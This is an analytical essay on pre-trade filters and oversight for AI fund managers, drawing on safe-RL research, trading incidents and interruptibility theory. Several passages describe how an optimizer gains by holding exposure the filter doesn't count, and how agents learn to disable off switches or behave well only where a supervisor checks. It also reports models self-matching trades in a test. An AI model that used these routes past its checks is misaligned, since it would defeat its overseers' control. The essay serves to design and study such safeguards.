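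Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal around pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a series of fallback actions, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state, such as a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in either task across five training runs. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that trained without a filter. The final policies trained with either filter had returns at least as high as those of the two methods.

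The filter that simulated fallback actions also made learning much faster on the circle task, where driving faster earns more reward but tends to bring the car closer to the wall. It made less difference on the other task, where the shortest route was often safe. This suggests a filter helps learning most when the profitable actions are close to the limit.

These results fit the theorem, but they cover only one robot and two tasks. The car can also stay safe simply by stopping, whereas a fund that stops trading can still breach its cap on illiquid assets after a withdrawal. The banned list is closer to the car's case, because a fund that owns no banned companies can always comply by buying nothing.

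### A reminder compared with order gates

*TradeGauntlet*, a preprint by four independent researchers, compares the effects of an instruction and a filter on AI trading systems. The researchers ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market for a single security, 1,440 with the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model made one decision per simulated minute for 12 minutes. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

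Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. In some sessions, the model's orders also had to pass through filters called gates. The per-order gate rejected an order if it was too large, if it would place the model's offers on one side at a third price level, or if it would trade with one of the model's own waiting orders. The aggregate gate added a cap on the total size of waiting orders on each side. A separate program then searched the record of each session for four suspect patterns and raised an alert if it found one.

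Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which the account trades with itself. The table omits sessions that used only the per-order gate, which the researchers ran with Haiku but not Sonnet. "Fills" is the smaller of lots bought and lots sold, averaged over complete sessions.

| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Fills |
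|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
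| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder greatly reduced Sonnet's alerts, with no detectable change in fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. Adding it had no detectable effect on Haiku's alerts but reduced its fills by about 2.8 lots. Haiku also gave at least one reply that the simulator couldn't read in 45 of 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it.

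The gates showed the opposite pattern, reducing Sonnet's fills by about 15% but not reducing Haiku's when the prompt contained only the task. Neither method preserved more fills for both models, so a fund would have to measure the effect on the model it uses. The study tested two models from one company and a single wording of the reminder, and the exact alert rates are uncertain because each row had only 30 Sonnet sessions.

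Most of the orders the gates blocked were unrelated to the alerts. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the price-level rule, 16 would have been self-matches, and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap. The price-level rule probably accounts for much of the 15% cost, although it prevented none of the alerts seen without gates. A gate that rejected only self-matches might have removed those alerts at a much lower cost, but the researchers didn't test one.

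A self-match alert requires a completed trade in which the account is both buyer and seller, and the gates reject every order that would produce such a trade. Gated sessions therefore couldn't raise this alert whatever the model tried to do, so its absence isn't evidence that the models showed restraint.

The researchers prove a similar result for the cap on totals. Let d be the amount that other traders are offering at the best prices when the model places an order. The aggregate gate admits the order only if the model's waiting orders on that side total at most m × d. One of the alerts can occur only if a group of waiting orders totals at least k × D, where D is the largest d for any order in the group. When the gate admits the last order in the group, the total is at most m × d, which can't exceed m × D. After that, the total can only fall, as orders trade or the model cancels them. The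 alert therefore can't occur if m is smaller than k. The study used m = 2 and k = 3, which ruled out this alert before any session began.

A count of issuer-cap breaches behind a filter is also poor evidence of restraint. Apart from passive breaches, the count would be zero whether the AI system proposed 10 units or 18. The orders the filter rejects are better evidence, so the fund should keep a record of them.

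Checks on single orders also missed activity that a cap on totals partly caught. An automated search found ways to benefit from moving the simulated price without triggering an alert or failing the single-order checks. The cap on totals reduced the largest gains by 37–44% when all waiting orders affected the price, but by 0–24% when only those near the current price did. These percentages are rough because repeated searches gave quite different results.

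Halving the cap reduced the gains further but also kept two ordinary market-making programs almost entirely out of the market. Under the original cap, a smaller market maker and two programs that made large purchases in stages had lost almost nothing.

Short tests can also understate how much trading a filter prevents. Both gates could include a rule that blocked new orders from any account that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders. With this rule and the aggregate cap in place, a large market-making program lost 14% of its volume in 12-minute sessions and 75% in one-hour sessions, where the rule stopped it repeatedly. A fund should therefore test a new filter long enough to cover the fund's busiest trading periods, such as a large withdrawal or a change of benchmark.

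## What do the filters miss?

A filter can let a breach through because its data is wrong, because someone overrides it, or because the breach comes from something it never checks. Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. They worried most about the malicious user, who has legitimate access to a system and tries to go beyond it. An AI fund manager also needs legitimate access, because it can't invest without sending orders.

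Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system must invoke it on every attempt.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

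Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how hard it is to meet all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended this check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the monitor, and with 200,000–300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

A fund has the same problem if it exempts anything from its order checks. Suppose it lets a program that buys securities each night to keep the portfolio in line with an index skip compliance, because the program makes no investment decisions. By Anderson's reasoning, that program is now part of the filter, and the fund has to protect and test it as carefully as the rest of it.

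A filter may still have gaps even if testers fail to break it. Anderson described "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers. Every known team had succeeded, but he argued that if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Likewise, a fund that pays testers to slip forbidden orders past its filter learns little about the gaps they don't find.

### Rules that a block can't enforce

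The simplest filter can only stop a bad order. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, these are all safety rules, which require that something bad never happens. It must also be possible to tell from the sequence of actions alone whether the program has kept the rule.

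A filter that receives only orders can enforce a cap on purchases or a ban on buying listed companies. It can't enforce a ban on trading with confidential information, because two managers can place the same order for the same shares when only one of them has seen the company's unpublished results.

Blocking orders also can't enforce rules that the fund must act to meet, such as "sell a newly banned company within ten days". The deadline makes this a safety rule, but a block enforces a rule only if stopping prevents the breach. A stopped computer program does nothing further, but a fund with all its orders blocked still owns the banned company on the eleventh day. Nor can a block make a fund cast a vote that its owner requires.

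The fund could fix this by having its filter send a sell order when the deadline approaches, since a filter that can insert actions can enforce some rules that one that only blocks can't. The sale would still need buyers, so if the fund owns 3 units of the banned company and the market can absorb only 0.2 units a day, selling takes 15 days whatever the filter does. The filter would also have to choose prices and timing, which would make it larger and harder to test. And if someone added a company to the banned list by mistake, the filter would sell the fund's holding, whereas a filter that only blocks would just stop the fund from buying more.

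### One label and 99 pension accounts

Even a small, well-tested rule engine depends on a large database that changes every day. Western Asset, the US bond manager, bought a mislabelled security for retirement accounts despite having a rule against the purchase, because a single change in its database had switched the rule off.

The security was a privately placed certificate from the Glen Meadow Pass-Through Trust. Its offering documents barred employee benefit plans covered by ERISA, the US law that protects workplace pensions. According to JD Supra's *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser Over Alleged Failure*, a law firm's digest of the SEC's order, compliance staff relied on the trading desk and on outside providers such as Bloomberg to describe new securities, and didn't independently review the offering documents. They first entered the certificates as asset-backed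 securities, which the system treated as ineligible for ERISA accounts.

Western Asset bought the first $50 million of the certificates on 31 January 2007. The next day, a compliance officer responded to an exception report from the overnight check by having the certificates' type changed to "corporate debt". The system used the type to determine eligibility, so this change made the certificates permissible for ERISA accounts. In all, Western Asset bought $204 million of them for 233 accounts, including more than $90 million for 99 ERISA accounts.

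The two regulators gave different accounts of the cause. SEC (2014) attributes the purchases to a coding error. The US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M*, released the same day, states that Western Asset's compliance system had picked up the restriction and that the firm overrode it. Both may be describing the change of type, which was a coding mistake and also removed a restriction that the system had been applying correctly. The SEC's order called the purchases negligent, so the firm apparently did not reclassify the asset deliberately to escape a limit. Western Asset neither admitted nor denied the findings.

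"Corporate debt" may have been a fair description, since market data providers also classed the certificates as a corporate security. The error was using that description to answer a legal question. According to the SEC's order, quoted in NYU Law's *Western Asset Management Company*, the bar was an "issuer-imposed restriction". It was a term of this particular sale, so nobody could have deduced it from the type of security.

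Checks after the trade relied on the same label, so they missed the error. A former client pointed it out in October 2008. Western Asset then searched its clients' guidelines for key words and concluded that it had breached none, although the restriction was in the issuer's documents. The SEC found that the search had missed relevant guidelines for two accounts. The firm sold the certificates in May and June 2009 at much lower prices and didn't tell most of the affected ERISA clients until August 2010.

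A fund can store legal eligibility in a field of its own and fill it only from the offering documents. It can also have the system list every purchase that a proposed data change would newly allow, and require a second person to approve the list. At Western Asset, such a list would have shown a barred security becoming available to pension accounts. But it works only for changes. If staff had entered the certificates as corporate debt on the first day, there would have been nothing to compare. The separate field, in turn, is only as good as the person or program that reads the documents. (A shield can go wrong in a similar way if its model of the environment is wrong.)

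### 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of an index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked one field that should have exposed the mistake, but its price feed was down. The system used a default price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

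A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's banking regulator, counts 65 of these as hard blocks and the rest as soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. One of them was meant to flag any basket above $100 million, but the missing price feed had affected it too, so the message showed only that the system couldn't find the total. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last confirmation box that did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

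The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's markets regulator, gives the amounts at each stage.

| Stage | Orders | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | 444 |
| Hard blocks stop orders | 58 | 248 |
| Trading system rejects orders on arrival | 7 | 7 |
| Remaining orders start to trade | 284 | 189 |
| Controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | 163 |
| Orders still free to trade at the end | 42 | 24.6 |

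The trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after sending it, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Nearly all of the 284 orders had partly traded, including those the controls later suspended. The last two rows therefore add up to about $1.4 billion less than $189 billion, though rounding could also explain the gap.

The FCA's announcement of its fine (FCA, 2024) puts the amount blocked at $255 billion, which combines the $248 billion and the $7 billion. Limits on size blocked only the $248 billion. The trading system rejected the other seven orders because data was missing or because markets had closed for a holiday. The PRA's 65 hard-block warnings are compatible with the FCA's 58 stopped orders, since an order that exceeded the limits on both value and number of shares could have produced two warnings.

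Citigroup lost $48 million, which was small compared with the mistake, partly because the trading algorithm spread its sales over the day. The sales still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares. The staff who were supposed to catch such orders missed this one. One team failed to escalate 284 alerts, and another team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have received. The trader discovered the error on a risk screen.

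Better warnings would have helped. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the pop-up may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, because it showed a long list in one window that they could clear with a single click. A system could group warnings by cause and put the total first. An AI system could easily read all 711 lines, but the fund would still depend on it to act on them.

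More hard blocks would remove that dependence. Linklaters lists four that UK regulators now expect, on the value of the whole basket, the value of each stock order, the size of each order relative to the stock's normal daily trading, and the price. Citigroup already applied the third block, set at 95% of average daily volume, to orders sent straight to market, but not to orders sent through its trading algorithms. According to the FCA, applying the same block to orders sent through the algorithms would have cancelled every order in the basket. The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, because only a test that follows an order through all of them can expose a gap like this.

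A hard block is useful only at the right threshold, which changes over time. If the owner of the public fund withdraws 20 units, the fund may need to sell far more in a week than its blocks normally allow. Someone then has to raise the limits and remember to lower them again. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident, in which the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders.

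### Orders that pass one at a time

Citigroup's hard blocks checked each stock order separately. The 291 orders that got past them were each worth no more than $2 billion but totalled $196 billion. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same kind of block in London would have prevented the incident.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion in London and cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower order limit alone would still have allowed 349 orders worth up to $87 billion in total. The basket limit protects much better against enormous errors, but a basket 50 times larger than the trader intended would be worth $2.9 billion and could still pass.

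Splitting an order can also get it past a limit. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and split it into two orders small enough to pass. They sent the first, for 2 million shares, but didn't notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

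Splitting a large order is normal, and nobody was trying to evade the limit, but a per-order limit restricts only the size of each piece. A filter can also treat two halves of one transaction as unrelated. Citigroup's monitoring system did this, and the trader hadn't told the monitoring desk about the pair.

Splitting an order is less likely to get around a fund's issuer cap, because the filter adds each order to existing holdings and unfilled orders. The cap can still fail if two orders arrive together. Suppose the fund holds 8.5 units of issuer A, and two AI agents each order 1 more at the same moment. If the filter checks both orders before it records either, it calculates a total of 9.5 units for each and passes both. The fund then ends up with 10.5 units, which is over the cap.

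The problem is worse when several managers have separate filters. If the fund divides its money among five managers and lets each hold up to 3 units of any issuer, every filter can work correctly while the fund holds 15 units of issuer A. Limiting each manager to 2 units would solve this, but a manager could then hold only 2 units of A even if the other four held none.

A shared count makes better use of the cap. Before an order goes out, the filter reserves room for it in one central record, then releases whatever the order doesn't use. With 8.5 units in the record, the first order for 1 unit brings the count to 9.5, and the filter rejects the second. But an agent that places many orders and completes few can use up the room that others need, and all trading has to stop if the central record fails. A total also covers only the quantity it adds up, which is one reason the aggregate cap in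 TradeGauntlet caught only part of what its single-order checks missed.

### Exposure through index funds and swaps

A filter can add up every order correctly and still undercount the fund's stake in issuer A, because the fund can profit or lose from A's shares without owning them. Suppose the fund owns 8 units of A's shares directly, has 30 units in an index fund that invests 6% of its money in A, and has a swap with a bank. Under the swap, the bank pays the fund any gains on 5 units of A's shares, and the fund pays the bank any losses plus interest. The PRA notes that such a swap can provide exposure to stocks without the expense of trading them.

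Look-through means counting what the fund holds indirectly. The table compares it with a filter that searches only for securities issued by A.

| Holding | Counted by issuer name | Counted with look-through | Loss if A falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Index fund | 0 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Swap | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 14.8 | 2.96 |

The simpler filter would allow the fund to buy 2 more units of A. But the fund already stands to lose almost 50% more than a fund with 10 units of A's shares and no other exposure to the company. Using the swap's market value wouldn't help, because a swap on normal terms is worth about zero at the outset.

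To look through a holding, the filter needs data on what the holding contains. Many index funds publish their holdings often, but other pooled funds may do so only a few times a year. Between reports, a cautious filter can count the largest stake the pooled fund could have in each company. If the public fund has 5 units in a pooled fund that may invest up to 20% in any one company, the filter counts 1 unit toward the cap for every company the pooled fund could own. With ten such pooled funds, it counts 10 units against each company, and the public fund can't buy shares in any of them. The ten pooled funds couldn't all have put their maximum into every company at once, so the filter would be blocking many safe purchases.

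A fund that holds options can go over its cap without placing an order, because the amount an option counts for changes with the share price. An option to buy A's shares gains or loses a fraction of what the shares do, called its delta. An option on 6 units of shares with a delta of 0.5 therefore counts as 3 units. If A's price rises 10% and the delta rises to 0.8, the option counts as 5.3 units (0.8 × 6.6). The filter has to leave some room under the cap for such increases when it approves options.

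The owner also has to decide whether positions that profit from a fall in A reduce the count. If they do, the fund can own 15 units of A's shares, hold a swap on 5 units that gains when A falls, and report 10. That fairly measures what the fund would lose if A fell while the swap lasts, but if the bank on the other side of the swap fails, the fund is left with 15.

Look-through creates a different problem for the banned list, which permits no holding at all. If a banned company makes up 0.5% of the index fund, the public fund indirectly owns 0.15 units of it. A strict ban therefore rules out almost any broad index fund that includes a banned company. An owner who wants to allow index funds can set a small threshold for indirect holdings, such as 0.2 units per company. The ban is then no longer absolute, and the owner rather than the programmer should make that choice.

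### Actions that are not orders

Pre-trade filters can miss decisions made after an order is placed, such as which accounts receive the bonds when a manager buys for many clients at once. In cherry-picking, the manager waits to see which trades make money and assigns those to favoured accounts. This can harm clients even if every account stays within its holding limits. InvestmentNews' *Western Asset agrees to $100M SEC penalty over cherry-picking scheme* (2026) reports that Western Asset settled charges over the allocation of trades. The criminal case against its former co-chief investment officer, who is accused of running the scheme, was continuing. Setting each account's share before the order goes out removes most of the opportunity for cherry-picking, provided nobody can edit the record afterwards.

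A fund that owns much of an economy has powers it can use without placing a trade. It can vote its shares and help appoint directors, and where it owns most of a company, it can usually get management to do what it wants. A filter on trades can't constrain these powers, because using them never invokes the filter. This is an inference from Anderson's first requirement, not a finding from a case in which an AI system used a fund's powers this way.

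A vote can break the issuer cap. Suppose the fund holds 6 units in each of two companies and votes for a merger between them. If the merger goes ahead at the same share values, the fund owns 12 units of one issuer. An overnight check would find the excess but probably record it as a passive breach because the fund made no trade, even though the fund's vote helped cause it.

A company that the fund owns can also trade in its place. Suppose the fund has a 60% stake in a company, 9 units out of 15, and gets it to buy 5 units of issuer A's shares. The company uses its own broker, so the order never reaches the fund's filter. The fund's share of the purchase is 3 units. If it already holds 8 units of issuer A directly, its total exposure rises to 11. A later check that looks through to the company's holdings could find this once the company reports its investments. The company could buy a banned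 business in the same way.

Filters that count holdings miss how a fund uses its ownership. A fund with 30% of each of a country's four largest banks might help elect directors who favour higher fees, or who refuse loans to competitors of companies the fund owns. Its holdings wouldn't change, so even a filter that traced every indirect holding perfectly wouldn't detect this. Issuer caps are designed to limit how much the fund can lose on one company, not how much influence it has over companies.

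Votes are the easiest of these actions to filter, because each one names a company, a resolution and a choice. A rule engine could block a vote for any merger that would put the fund over its cap, or send every vote on a director to a person for review. Messages to companies are much harder to filter. "We would be disappointed to see that loan renewed" contains no instruction that a simple rule could match, but a director who owes the fund their seat may well act on it.

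The owner can instead limit the fund's voting power directly. Norway caps its sovereign wealth fund at 10% of a listed company's voting shares, and an order filter can check this limit because the fund has to buy shares to gain votes. The cap is less useful for a fund that already owns controlling stakes, and holding 10% of every large company may still give a fund considerable influence.

A simpler measure is to give the AI system no access to the voting platform and no direct contact with the companies, so people have to cast the votes and talk to the boards. The system can still affect the outcome if those people mostly follow its recommendations, which the trade filter doesn't check.

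## When does an optimizer gain by working around the filter?

A filter leaves the optimizer's objective unchanged. If that objective still rewards holding more of issuer A than the cap allows, any extra exposure to A that the filter fails to count will raise the AI system's score, by an amount the fund can calculate.

### The value of one more unit

Let x be the portfolio, J(x) its score under the objective, and g(x) the amount that the filter counts toward a limit c. The best score the optimizer can reach is

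V(c) = maximum of J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c

Suppose the limit binds, meaning that the optimizer would hold more if it could. At the best permitted portfolio x*, there is a number λ for which

J′(x*) = λ g′(x*)

Without this equality, the optimizer could rearrange the portfolio and score higher without using more of the limit. Now loosen the limit by a small amount dc. The portfolio changes by dx and uses exactly the new room, so g′(x*)dx = dc. The score rises by J′(x*)dx = λ g′(x*)dx = λ dc, which gives

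dV/dc = λ

This λ is the limit's shadow price, and the multiplier in Lagrangian training fluctuates around it. If the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero. For example, an optimizer that would hold only 7 units of issuer A without a cap gains nothing from getting around a cap of 10.

For example, suppose a capped asset earns 8% a year, the best alternative earns 5%, and the objective is expected return. In a $1 trillion fund, moving 1%, or $10 billion, from the alternative to the capped asset adds 3% of that amount, or $300 million, a year. The optimizer gets the same gain whether the owner raises the cap from 10% to 11%, or the cap stays at 10% and the fund holds 11% while the filter counts only 10%.

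The shadow price usually falls as the holding grows, because each further unit adds less to a risk-adjusted objective. If the advantage shrinks steadily from 3% at the cap to zero at 18% of the fund, escaping the cap completely is worth $1.2 billion a year, half of what it would be worth if the advantage stayed at 3%.

Holding an asset in a form that the filter doesn't count also costs something, such as a fee to a bank. The optimizer gains only if

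λ > k + q

where k is the extra cost per unit and q is the expected loss to its score, per unit, from being caught. With a fee of 1% and no risk of detection, the gain falls from $300 million to $200 million for each 1% of the fund. Detection counts in q only if it lowers the optimizer's score. A fine that the fund pays out of a separate budget changes nothing for a system whose objective is portfolio return.

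A fund can estimate λ, the shadow price, for each of its limits. Conventional portfolio programs report it along with their solution. For a learned policy, the fund can train one copy with a cap of 10 and another with a cap of 11, then compare their scores in a simulated market. Compliance staff should first check the limits with the highest shadow prices, because a mislabelled security or a loose definition there would raise the optimizer's score most. The estimate depends on the optimizer's own forecasts. If the optimizer forecasts a return of 8% from an asset that will earn 4%, its incentive to get around the cap is as strong as if the forecast were correct, and the fund loses money when it does so.

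Giving the optimizer its own copy of the cap protects the fund's hedges but doesn't lower the cap's shadow price, λ. If both copies count exposure the same way, a program that solves for the best portfolio will buy any uncounted exposure available to it once λ exceeds the cost of doing so. It needs no training or intention to do this, because that portfolio has the highest score. The optimizer's copy should therefore count exposure as broadly as possible, including exposure held through derivatives and other funds, even where the filter can't.

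### Learning from interruptions

A learning agent has to discover through experience that it can gain by working around the filter. Whether it discovers this depends on how its training treats actions that someone else changed. Orseau and Armstrong studied this question in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for agents that a person sometimes stops.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. Its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor work and never meant the shutdowns to count as part of the task. An agent that expects to lose reward from interruptions might also learn to prevent them, such as by disabling the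 button.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

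Two common learning algorithms differ on this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning uses R + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses R + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

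If a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, one choice gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other gives 1 but leads to a state where interruptions force a step with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, the choices are worth 1.8 and 2. If interruptions come at least half the time, the second is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the first. A slightly modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, fixes this by computing its target with the action that its own policy would have chosen next.

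They also prove that an idealized agent can be safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. This agent learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run it, but the result counters the claim that any sufficiently capable agent must resist being stopped.

These proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the chance of an interruption can approach certainty only gradually. A hard block on the banned list fails this condition because it never lets a purchase through. A Q-learning manager behind such a block would get no evidence about the returns of banned companies. Its estimate would stay at its starting value or, if it used a neural network, depend on the returns of similar companies it had been allowed to buy.

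### Two ways to escape a filter

Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis from interruptions to any change that something outside the agent makes to its actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy assigns to a.

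Suppose the fund holds 8 units of issuer A, and the policy orders 5 more with probability 50%, 2 more with probability 30% and none with probability 20%. A filter that removes the forbidden 5-unit order and rescales the remaining probabilities makes the fund buy 2 units with probability 60% and none with probability 40%. P_A can also depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might run the AI system in a simulated market and let it trade only if it behaves well there.

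Langlois and Everitt identify two incentives an agent may have in this setting. An adversarial state incentive leads it toward states where the filter restricts it less, such as those the supervisor can't observe. An AI fund manager could drift into assets for which the filter has poor data. An adversarial policy incentive leads the agent to shape its policy so that the filter intervenes less in its current state. The manager could then pass the supervisor's simulation without being any safer in the real market.

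The second incentive also covers ordinary compliance. An AI system that learns to order 2 units of issuer A because the filter always cuts an order for 5 is avoiding intervention in the way the fund wants. Learning to avoid intervention becomes harmful when the exposure the filter counts differs from the fund's real exposure, because the system can then avoid intervention without reducing the real exposure.

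### Which learning rules respond to the filter

Langlois and Everitt compare four learning rules. The proofs come down to whether P_A appears in the equation that each rule solves.

Q-learning solves an equation that contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over the next actions, but not P_A. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without a filter, and the agent has neither incentive. It keeps ordering 5 units however often the filter cuts the order, and does nothing to avoid the cuts.

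Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa and draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy. P_A again drops out, and the standard proof that repeated improvement leads to the best policy applies as if there were no filter.

Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed, so its estimates include the filter's future interventions. But when it picks the current action, it compares actions as if the filter would leave each one unchanged. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. The rule can also fail to converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where the filter intervenes only if the policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best while the filter is inactive, but committing to it triggers the filter, which makes it look bad.

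Reward maximization tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy and build on the ones that do well, work this way. The total includes the filter's effects, so the best policy is the one that earns the most reward with the filter in place, and both incentives are present.

One experiment shows the difference by letting an agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, with a 10% chance of getting the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either setting. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. Each method produced the same final policy in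 all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from these rewards.

| Learning rule | Setting it chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

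An agent that always chose the real task and did it properly would have averaged 1.8. Only evolution strategies scored higher, by behaving well where the supervisor was looking. They also needed far more training data than the other methods, which is one reason pure reward maximization is fairly rare in reinforcement learning.

Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed. What a fund can learn from its log of rejected orders likewise depends on how its AI system is trained. If training doesn't account for the filter, frequent rejections show what the system would do without it. If training responds to the filter, a short list of rejections may mean that the system has learned the limit or that it has found exposure the filter doesn't count.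 To tell which, the fund has to compare the filter's figures with a separate, fuller count of its holdings.

The filter in this experiment followed a fixed rule. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues in which the filter was a trained model, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it. A check that only adds numbers can't be fooled this way, but a language model that decides which assets count as liquid might be.

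### Blind to the filter, blind to damage

An agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores those it should avoid. Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules on two small grid worlds adapted from earlier work. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky along the way for a small reward, but random moves then replaced most of its own.

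In both the off-switch and whisky worlds, something replaces the agent's chosen action with another, and learning rules differ in whether they account for this. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Single runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes wavered on the off switch, probably because training was unstable.

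A fund could face the same choice. Suppose the AI system's heavy trading in thin markets leads brokers to refuse half its later orders. A system whose training ignored altered orders would plan as if all its later orders would succeed and keep trading heavily.

Ignoring the filter has a drawback even when nothing gets damaged, because the learner would keep proposing trades that the filter then spoils, like the broken hedge described earlier. The fund wants its system to account for the cap in its plans without looking for ways past it, and none of these four rules separates the two behaviors. Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar problem open. If people interrupt an agent every night at a fixed hour, the agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

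Designers can partly control whether an agent learns to account for changes to its actions by choosing which action the training program records. Q-learning ignores the change if the program records the executed action, but treats it as part of how the environment responds if the program records the proposed action. A fund could record the executed order when the filter steps in and the proposed order when a broker refuses. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the proposed action works only if the change depends solely on the state and what the policy does there. It wouldn't work for a supervisor who judges the policy by its behaviour in a separate simulation.

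### What this means for language models

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which make outputs with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. None of the theorems above covers these methods. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly over policies can easily be made safely interruptible.

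Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in one extra experiment. The agent chose among three options that paid 1, 0 and −1, and the environment modified its choices to favour whichever options the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always picked the option that paid 1, and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to pick mostly the worst option, because the environment would then switch to a better one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54. It responded to the modification without making good use of it, and Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work.

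How a developer sets up training probably matters more than this result. Training usually credits the text the model wrote, which for a trading agent includes the order it proposed. If the filter checks only that order, the filter's response is part of the environment, and a policy gradient pushes the model toward whatever earns more reward given that response. In principle, this is reward maximization, with both of the incentives that Q-learning lacks. A fund therefore can't assume that a language model trained behind its filter will ignore the filter.

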